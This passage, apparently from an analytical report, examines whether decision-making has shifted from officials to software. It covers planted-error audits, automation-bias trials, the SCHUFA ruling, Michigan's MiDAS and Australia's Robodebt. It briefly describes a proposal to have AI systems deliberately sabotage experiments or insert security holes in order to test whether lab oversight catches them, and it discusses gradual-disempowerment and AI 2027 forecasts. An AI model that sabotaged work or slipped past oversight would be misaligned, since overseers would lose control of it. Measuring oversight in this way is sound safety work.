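Suppose officials override 2 percent of 100,000 recommendations, or 2,000. The system might be right 98 percent of the time, with officials catching every error, or it might be right 90 percent of the time, with officials catching one error in five and letting 8,000 wrong decisions through. Officials who rejected every fiftieth recommendation without reading any of them would also produce the same override rate.

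An investigator can tell these offices apart by mixing 500 deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones and counting how many the officials reject.

| | Real errors | Overrides | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 98% right, officials catch every error | 2,000 | 2,000 | About 500 |
| System 90% right, officials catch one error in five | 10,000 | 2,000 | About 100 |
| Officials reject every fiftieth recommendation unread | Any number | 2,000 | About 10 |

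The result also gives an estimate of how many errors the system makes. If officials never reject a correct recommendation, the number of real errors is the number of overrides divided by the catch rate. With 2,000 overrides and 100 of the 500 planted errors caught, the estimate is 2,000 / 0.2 = 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between about 8,500 and 12,100.

Airports already use this method. Software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office would have to withdraw each planted error before it affected an applicant. The planted errors would also have to resemble the system's real ones, because officials might spot an impossible birth date every time but miss a misread tenancy agreement. Officials who know about the test may also become more careful, which is good for applicants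 but means the measured catch rate may hold only while the test continues.

Chan and colleagues propose something similar for AI laboratories. In a controlled setting, a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert security holes, then record the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches. They warn that a protected test environment is less realistic than normal work. They also propose recording defects found in real AI output, grouped by how thoroughly people had reviewed it. That avoids the artificial setting but misses defects that nobody finds.

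Planted errors also measure real authority directly. If officials accept 80 percent of the wrong recommendations, the outcome in those cases depends on the computer, even if the officials believe they are deciding. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the share of errors the officials catch is an estimate of E, the probability that the superior knows enough to make her own choice.

Some institutions could not accept planted errors, even from a careful investigator. A court, for example, could hardly give judges false risk scores about real defendants. It could instead ask other judges to decide a sample of old cases without seeing the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these judges disagree with the computer in 120 of 1,000 cases, and that the original judges, who saw the scores, agreed with it in 102 of those 120, or 85 percent. Judges also disagree with each other, so the court needs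 a third group to decide the same 120 cases without the scores. If this group agrees with the computer in 60 percent of them, the computer's advice accounts for only 25 of the 85 percentage points.

### Do people correct automated advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Each doctor assessed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already a year old and is now several generations behind. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases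 were about 23 points lower.

The doctors therefore corrected some but not all of the bad advice. The sample was small, and the cases were written, so no patient could contradict the computer. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice.

Better advice can also make people less careful. In a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications each. Those with a high-quality AI assistant put in less effort and judged less accurately than those with a poorer one. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a superior investigates less when her subordinate's advice improves. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will catch the same share of errors after a software upgrade.

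Older experiments in public administration were more reassuring. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People followed a prediction by an algorithm no more readily than the same prediction by a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had recently made them more alert.

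These results conflict with the doctors' trial less than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust computers more than experts, and people may follow both too readily. An investigator who wants to find out who settles a case needs the catch rate, whether or not people would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green criticised the usual policy response, human oversight. He examined 41 policies that require or recommend it and argued that people are mostly unable to correct algorithms as the policies expect. He also argued that having a human reviewer gives agencies an excuse to use faulty algorithms, because the reviewer appears to make them safe and can take the blame when they fail. Green wanted agencies to justify using an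 algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

The first objection is too sweeping if it covers every office, since the share of errors reviewers catch varies with the task, the workload and the system. But Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and an agency could meet it by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch. Without such a test, a rule that "a human must review each decision" doesn't guarantee that the person checks the decision before approving it.

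AI developers can make the same mistake when they test their products. Seck counts "silent errors", wrong decisions that take effect without being flagged for human review. In a test on eleven appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment, Seck's own system made none, while two standard AI agents made five or six each. Eleven cases are too few to compare the systems reliably. The count also treats an error as caught once the system refers it to a person. If that person catches only one error in five, most of the referred errors will still take effect.

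### When a score is the decision

European law has to deal with real authority because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies might try to avoid the rule by having one firm's computer calculate a score and another firm's employee sign the refusal.

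*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned an arrangement of this kind. In the case, C-634/21, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

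The judges rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The judges ruled that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the rule would be easy to avoid. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

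Such scoring is therefore unlawful, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception.

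The ruling applies the distinction between formal and real authority to an actual dispute. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how strongly banks draw on the score. Anyone who brings a similar case against another scoring company will need comparable evidence about that company's clients.

Refusing "almost all" applicants with low scores also does not prove that the score caused the refusals. Banks that refuse 95 percent of these applicants might be following the score, or they might have refused most of the same people after reading their bank statements. Researchers could measure the difference the score makes by having loan officers decide a sample of applications without it. The law rightly does not require such a trial, because an applicant needs an explanation of the score even if another method would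 have produced the same refusal. But a researcher who claims that the score changed who gets loans does need the comparison.

In February 2025 the same court added to the right to an explanation in another case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had rejected a customer after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation might, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. An explanation makes a decision easier to contest, because a person who knows which fact counted against her can show that it is wrong.

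### Can anyone change the outcome?

Statistics on appeals have the same weakness as the override rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rejected applicants appeal and 50 win. Perhaps half of all refusals were wrong, or perhaps only people with strong cases appealed. The investigator can find out by re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

A successful appeal may correct one case and leave the system as it was. *Who Can Change Course* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to connect a well-founded challenge to a decision that can change practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to someone responsible, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the power to carry out a correction. An advisory panel doesn't provide this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An investigator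 could test for the capacity by tracing particular complaints from the first letter to any resulting change.

Tran also asks whether an institution is still realistically able to act on its decision, and calls this "retained option value". In one of Tran's invented examples, a hospital committee has the authority to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In another, a hospital could easily change suppliers, but nobody has the authority to do so or a duty to consider complaints.

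A switch-off trial tests for the first hospital's problem. The trial should last long enough that staff can't get through it on overtime and goodwill alone. It should measure the quality of decisions as well as their number, because an office could clear its caseload by approving everyone. Tran considers a tested migration to another supplier, a funded continuity plan and experienced staff stronger evidence than a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to terminate.

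Keeping experienced staff and a spare process costs money, as Tran acknowledges, and not every institution can have both for every system. The ideas are also harder to measure than to describe. Tran applies a related framework to international statistics on the United States, China and France, and concludes that the statistics leave correction and exit largely unmeasured. Progress in measuring them will have to come from records of individual decisions.

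### Does delegation weaken the power to object?

The ability to take work back may decline as people stop doing it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts this into a model:

C next year = C · (1 − δD − αU)

In Sahoo's model, people's capacity to contest AI recommendations (C) shrinks as AI makes a larger share of decisions without human deliberation (D). It also shrinks when people don't use it (U is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise). Sahoo sets the yearly loss at 8 percent for full delegation (δ) and 9 percent for disuse (α). If AI makes every decision and nobody uses the capacity, it falls by 17 percent a year and halves in less than four years. If AI makes half the decisions and people keep using the capacity, it falls by 4 percent a year and takes about 17 years to halve.

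In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With other values for the losses, this takes 8 to 50 years. Measures such as public registers of challenges delay the fall but do not prevent it. Sahoo argues that policymakers can trust the conclusion because capacity falls below that point under every setting.

They should not, because the equation assumes the outcome. Agencies in it cannot hire or train anyone, so capacity, C, can never rise, and any lasting delegation above a fixed minimum eventually reduces it to nearly nothing. Changing δ and α alters only how fast this happens.

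The evidence for the inputs is also poor. One source for the loss of professional skills is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, an article about a different kind of forgetting which, judging by its title, found no decay over time. Sahoo also checks the model against US budget data and reports that spending on prevention was $150 billion in 2007, or about 86 percent of federal spending. Total federal spending that year was more than $2 trillion, so $150 billion cannot have been 86 percent of it.

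The underlying idea is still plausible, and agencies could test it by planting the same kinds of errors every year and seeing whether officials catch fewer of them. This would be better than Sahoo's proposal to watch whether people challenge AI recommendations less often, because challenges also become rarer when the recommendations improve. Sahoo also gives a useful warning that a formal complaint procedure may reassure people enough to delegate even more if objections are welcome but almost never succeed.

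Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers five tests on a much larger scale, meant to show whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies or breaking away from it. The tests are whether simple trends still predict AI performance, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, whether audits and incident reports still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and law can adapt within years. Makrehchi sets no numerical thresholds, so two people could apply the same test to the same facts and disagree.

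Even with thresholds, the tests would not show who decides in a particular office. All five could point to continuity while a tax authority handed every ruling to a computer, much as the Dutch grants office did with its routine decisions in the 1980s. The audit test comes closest to being useful here, because an agency could check whether its wrong decisions were increasing faster than its capacity to find them.

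### What a diagnosis has to report

Suppose an investigator wants to test the earlier claim that, since 2024, software has settled most housing-benefit refusals in one office. She should report how she chose the files, how many refusals went out before anyone opened the file, and how the total changes if she counts the doubtful cases differently. She should also give the catch rate for planted errors, with its margin of error, and describe those errors so that readers can judge whether they were realistic. The results of complaints and of any switch-off trial would show whether the office could still reverse the change.

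She also has to distinguish deciding individual cases from setting policy. If the office's managers wrote the software's rules and changed them twice last year, the software may decide the refusals while the managers still control the policy. If only the supplier can change the rules, or nobody knows how to, the managers have lost much more authority.

To show a transition, the report also needs a starting point. The investigator cannot plant errors in past cases, so she may have to use old staffing levels, time records and interviews to work out who settled refusals before 2024. This evidence will usually be weaker than her evidence about the present.

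Finally, she should state what would refute the claim before she sees any results. She could plant 500 wrong refusals at random among the real ones, including those no official normally opens. If officials stop 272 or more, chance is unlikely to explain a catch rate above half, and the claim that software settles most refusals is false for errors of that kind. If they stop 228 or fewer, the claim passes the test. Any number in between is inconclusive, and she would have to plant more errors or admit that she does not know.

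## Where has decision-making already shifted?

Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer decide tens of thousands of fraud cases between 2013 and 2015. In 2015 Australia's welfare agency began using software to calculate debts and demand repayment. Neither system used advanced AI. Both made so many mistakes that courts and official reviewers later investigated them, leaving a detailed record of who decided what.

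### Michigan's fraud cases

The agency and several contractors began developing the software, known as MiDAS, in 2011. They wanted it to settle as many parts of a claim as possible without staff. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal, describes the software's logic trees, or chains of if-then questions. The program recorded fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain answers to multiple-choice questions.

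The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The last column of the table is calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
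| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The computer alone settled 64 percent of these cases. Another 4,955 cases had already gone to appeal, and the agency did not say how many of them an investigator had seen. With those cases included, the computer alone settled between 59 percent of the fraud findings, if investigators had seen every appealed case, and 67 percent, if they had seen none.

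Early accounts put the error rate higher. The Associated Press (2017) reported 93 percent, but only for the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases that the agency reviewed. Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, most of those whose fraud findings were reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A fraud finding carried a 400 percent penalty, as Gilman notes in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, which would add $4,000 to an overpayment of $1,000.

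Investigators did not protect claimants from a bad rule. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the cases in which staff had taken some part. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it traced 72 percent of the determinations it reversed to its practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, her pay comes to $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden seven weeks of wages. An official could apply the practice carefully and still accuse an honest person. The US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

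The investigators may not be responsible for the gap between 85 and 44 percent, because they saw only the cases referred to them, and the evidence in those may have been stronger from the start. The figures also don't show how often investigators overrode the computer, because they cover only cases that ended in a penalty. The override rate would be nearly half if investigators had dropped another 20,000 accusations, and zero if they had dropped none.

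Claimants appealed only about 7 percent of the fraud findings, and the agency reversed 70 percent of the rest when it later reviewed them, so the low appeal rate did not show that the findings were sound. Many people may not have known there was anything to appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* describes a system that "lacked human oversight", gave the accused little or no notice and in many instances failed to allow an appeal. The court was summarising what it called "most accounts" early in the case, before any trial, but the agency's own review supports much of the description.

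### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, made the same averaging mistake over longer periods. It was meant to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a system that divided a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what she had reported, and invited her to explain any difference. If she could not show that her own figures were right, the department demanded repayment.

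For years, officials had compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to review the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply exact figures. The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described the change in an overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to direct people to the website.

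The department's trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many of the others had moved or thought that their dealings with the department were long over. If someone did not respond, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. By 27 January 2017 this had happened to 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme. Some of them had responded and confirmed that their yearly income total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then spread it across the year.

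AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". That finding covers only the scheme's first online phase. The 2015 trials had used staff instead of the automated process, but the staff also relied on tax data to raise a debt when people did not respond. As in Michigan, involving an official did little good when the official had to follow the same rule.

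The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion, or roughly A$4,100 each, from about 433,000 people on the basis of averaging. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The class action covered about 648,000 people. For most of the others, the department had worked out the debt from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied. Those cases would need a separate category in any count of who decided, because software started them but evidence about the person's actual pay determined the amount.

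### What the inquiries had to prove

The inquiries established all this without any theory of machine intelligence. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission described Robodebt's automation as "a system of business rules" and found it extremely rigid. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, as saying that it was not technically an AI system. To show that software had determined the debts, investigators needed to know what the rules were, how many cases had gone through them and whether anyone had checked the results, and they would have needed the same facts about a far more capable system.

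It took much longer to find out what officials had known. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior public servants had known the scheme was unlawful, and the judge remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later reviewed thousands of documents and heard from more than forty witnesses, publishing its findings in 2026. It found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It also found that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, in 2017. The commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as a minister and later became prime minister.

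These findings do not show that everyone involved knew the scheme was unlawful, and the commission had too little admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. Establishing motives can take much more evidence than establishing who settled the cases. In January 2017, the department could already count the debts based on averaging.

### What people still controlled

In Australia, software determined individual debts under a scheme that the department's officials designed in late 2014. Lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy warned that averaging might be unlawful, and that department advised that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that reached cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. Officials and ministers kept control of the software and used it to carry out a decision that they could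 have changed at any time. Most recipients had no practical way to resist that decision.

The Dutch childcare-benefit affair involved a smaller transfer of decision-making. The tax authority used a self-learning program to pick out applications that seemed likely to contain errors or fraud, which officials then checked, so the program strongly influenced which families were investigated. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the program had unlawfully used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But people were responsible for how harshly the state treated families. Officials decided what each family owed and often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, on a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair.

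By 2023 only four claimants remained in a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, suing two of the agency's supervisors. The appeal court ruled for the supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023). The remaining claims concerned only cases in which the state offered some protection before taking benefits away, and the claimants had not shown that those procedures violated clearly established law. So a computer can settle a case without any official being liable for the result, and a court's rejection of a damages claim does not mean it found that officials made the decision.

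### Did people take the decisions back?

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system make fraud findings in August 2015, less than two years after the first of the reviewed cases. The agency reported in 2017 that only trained staff had been allowed to make them since then. A settlement in a federal lawsuit made the new practices binding, as the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Returning the decisions to staff was probably easier because the agency still had investigators who knew the work.

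Compensation came much later. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes seven years of litigation over the seizure of people's pay and tax refunds. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the department's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Just over 3,000 people shared it, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, from the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. The agency's review had covered cases against nearly 50,000 people.

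Later figures suggest that the return to human control was only partial. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news service, reports on a state audit covering January 2020 to December 2022. The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9 percent of them after manual review, which suggests that staff had taken that work back. It also opened 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 73 percent of them, partly through rules built into MiDAS. About 800,000 were still open at the end, and in nearly 80 percent of those the agency had made no payment.

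Some of those claims were no doubt fraudulent. But if a computer's flag triggers an investigation and nobody opens the file for a year, the computer has in effect decided that the claimant will not be paid during that year, even though only an official can find her guilty of fraud. An agency can return the final decision to its staff and still leave software in control of delays, which may matter more to someone who cannot pay the rent.

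Australia took longer to reverse course. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after a wave of complaints, then restarted it after the Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. Wilson had misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, so the outside check failed because it depended on what officials chose to disclose. Based on figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), 81 percent of the scheme's about 1.15 million reviews came after the first phase, when the faults were already public.

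In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government then announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and promised to cancel the existing ones and refund the money. It also paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment will start to receive payments in mid-2028.

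Ending averaging removed the rule that had done the damage, but it did not necessarily put officials back in charge of each debt. The government promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and intended to keep making them. One change that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed would return a particular decision to staff. The agency marks some recipients as vulnerable, and the commission wanted it to stop these markers from expiring automatically and to have staff speak to the person before removing one.

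### Signs of a shift with current AI

MiDAS and Robodebt followed written-out rules. Current AI can go beyond such rules, and some of the people who run large institutions believe that authority is already moving to it. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Shehu, the chief AI officer of a large American public university, describes tools that began by summarising documents and now recommend, sort and prioritise. Scheduling assistants that used to propose meeting times now confirm them. Other programs suggest which tasks deserve attention, and some institutions use AI in admissions. In her view, people accept one recommendation, then hundreds, and the software ends up making small decisions that nobody chose to hand over.

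Shehu's account of drift is believable and comes from someone in a position to see it, but it contains no counts. Confirming a meeting is a trivial decision that anyone can undo. Admissions decisions matter far more, but to show that they have shifted to software, we would need to know how often staff depart from its advice and whether they would have chosen the same students without it. Shehu also suggests that AI has become infrastructure once its failure feels like an infrastructure failure. That fits the idea of a switch-off trial, but people also complain loudly when their email stops working, and until recently email made no decisions for them.

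Shehu's greatest worry is that institutions will no longer be able to explain their decisions, because nobody can trace how a modern AI model reaches its output. A student who appeals wants to know why the decision went against her, and the model's average accuracy does not explain that. The difficulty is real, but it can arise without a complicated model. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and recipients still could not understand their debts because the notices did not explain them.

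### Why adoption figures do not settle it

Surveys of AI use cannot fill the gap, because they count organisations, not decisions. They would count Michigan's agency, where a computer settled 40,195 fraud cases, the same as an office whose staff use AI to tidy up their memos.

The surveys show that many organisations have changed less than the headline adoption figures suggest. The Oman Observer cites research by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that only 21 percent of organisations using generative AI had fundamentally redesigned any of their workflows. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, nearly two-thirds of organisations had not begun to extend AI across the enterprise, and only 39 percent reported an effect on enterprise-wide earnings.

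These figures are evidence against the idea that AI has already taken over decisions throughout the economy. If a company has barely changed its workflows, the same people probably still make most of its decisions. Even a count of the companies that use AI agents would be hard to interpret, because it would include both agents that draft refunds for an employee to approve and agents that send the money themselves.

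Earnings are also a poor guide to whether decision-making has shifted. A firm can hand thousands of decisions to software and gain nothing, perhaps because it has to pay for correcting the mistakes. The Australian government expected a budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through its new debt scheme, Robodebt, but the scheme ended in refunds and compensation. The financial result alone doesn't show that software had decided hundreds of thousands of cases in the meantime. AI could also raise a company's profits by making its staff faster while they still make every decision.

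### The cases compared

The table applies the six indicators to the two cases with detailed records and the two that are less well measured. "No figure" means the evidence above does not measure the indicator, not that nothing changed.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | AI tools at Shehu's university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases closed without a human | 59–67% of fraud findings | No exact figure, but no meaningful human part in calculating or notifying debts in the first online phase | Officials checked the selected files | No figure |
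| Override rate | No figure, because dropped accusations are missing | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Time per case | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Control of the objective | The agency, within limits set by the US Department of Labor | Officials and ministers | The tax authority, with courts interpreting the law | Partly the suppliers, who can add features overnight |
| Contestability | About 7% of findings appealed, and 70% of the rest later reversed | Recipients had to disprove the debt, and the Ombudsman's check failed | Weak until the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law in 2019 | Students can appeal, but may get no usable reason |
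| Ability to work without the system | Staff took over fraud findings in 2015, with a large backlog of investigations by 2022 | Staff had managed about 20,000 reviews a year before the scheme | No figure | No trial reported |
| Did authority move? | Yes, for most fraud findings | Yes, for debts based on averaging | In part, for choosing whom to investigate | Plausible for small decisions, but not measured |
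| Did it move back? | Yes for fraud findings, less clearly for delays | Averaging ended, but automated decisions remain | No figure for the selection of files | No sign of it in her account |

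## Can institutions be assessed without taking a view on the singularity?

When a benefits office lets software decide which claims to refuse, people can ask whether the power to decide has really moved, where the arrangement will lead, and what anyone should do about it. In medical terms, the answers are a diagnosis, a prognosis and a prescription.

Diagnosis depends least on one's view of the singularity. Courts and reviewers worked out who had decided that people had committed fraud in Michigan or owed debts in Australia without asking what AI would be able to do in 2030, and no forecast about 2030 could change their findings.

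AI companies are the exception. If Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, some authority may have shifted inside the firm, and AI has also taken over part of the work of producing better AI. Measuring how far this has gone provides evidence about both institutional change and the singularity.

### Rival forecasts

A forecast must make assumptions about how fast AI will change and how fast institutions will adopt it. Two publications from April 2025 became the standard statements of opposing views.

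AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, while the United States and China race each other. The scenario was faster than its authors' own median forecasts, but they have since moved towards it. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that in response to METR's findings about Anthropic, they now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

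The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the other view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so they expect it to transform society. But they think AI affects people only when somebody deploys it, and that deployment is slow because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Better AI would not remove obstacles of this kind, even if the AI improved itself. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects the effects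 to take decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. METR's findings have not settled the dispute. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Even if both sides agreed on how fast AI is advancing in the laboratories, they could still disagree about how soon an institution such as a tax office would change.

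In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued that people were paying too much attention to the dispute over an intelligence explosion. In three years AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous problem in mathematics, and nobody calls that an explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. The world would then face much the same problems with or without an explosion. Steady improvement can also have sudden effects, because firms adopt a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself. Economists have found that electrification and computer-controlled machines quickly raised productivity in the places that adopted them, before the gains levelled off.

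Smith also thinks that if an explosion is possible, people can do little about it. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2032 to 2037, and he doesn't believe anyone could stop progress completely. This part of his argument is weaker, because five years is long enough for an institution to change. Michigan, for example, took less than two years to stop having a computer make its fraud findings.

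### How speed affects institutions

Smith is right that an office may not need to consider whether progress is accelerating, but it does need to consider how fast progress is. Suppose an agency needs three years to write rules for an AI system, train its staff and test the result. If its supplier brings in a fundamentally different system every six years, the rules fit the system in use half the time. If a new system arrives every four years, they fit a quarter of the time, and if one arrives every three years or sooner, they are always out of date by the time they take effect.

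Once an agency has fallen behind, it makes no difference whether steady or runaway progress was the cause. But an agency that copes with a new system every six years could keep coping under steady progress, while runaway progress would shorten the intervals until it failed. A forecast of whether an agency will cope therefore requires a view on how fast progress will be, but not on what is causing it.

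Alzaidi, the management consultant who wrote in the Oman Observer, considers this gap in speed the deeper danger. He argues that institutions should learn to adapt faster even if the singularity arrives late or in a weak form, because faster adaptation would also help them under gradual change. This is a good argument for reform, but it doesn't establish how fast an agency needs to be. If the agency took one year instead of three to write its rules, they would be up to date three-quarters of the time for a system that changed every four years. They would still fail if a runaway brought a new system every six months.

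### Disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the best-known prognosis that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It begins with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests. People can steer these systems directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, writers and audiences, which pushes them to keep people reasonably content.

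AI could weaken that second source of influence. Firms and agencies that replace people with cheaper and better machines gain an advantage, and competitors that refuse may fall behind. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them. Elections and markets continue, but people have less to bargain with. Losses in one area then cause losses in others, because wealth buys political influence, governments set the rules of the economy, and culture shapes what voters and buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even without a plot by a machine or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

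*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how the process would end in each area. In the economy, people would lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated content might exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy could govern effectively without democratic participation. Sahoo argues that officials might go along with this because an institution that treats human deliberation as a slow and expensive step will try to remove it, even while people keep their votes and formal authority.

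Political scientists have long argued that something similar happens in countries where the government relies on oil revenue instead of taxes, and so has less need to listen to its citizens. But institutions can also support people whose labour they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, although pensioners vote and much of the money comes from people who still work.

The argument also depends on which tasks people still do. If AI does 95 percent of a firm's work and the last 5 percent is essential, a strike by the remaining staff could still halt the firm. They lose that power only when machines can do the essential tasks too. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI to eventually become good enough to replace people almost everywhere they matter. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become that capable has a reason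 to doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen.

### Would people resist?

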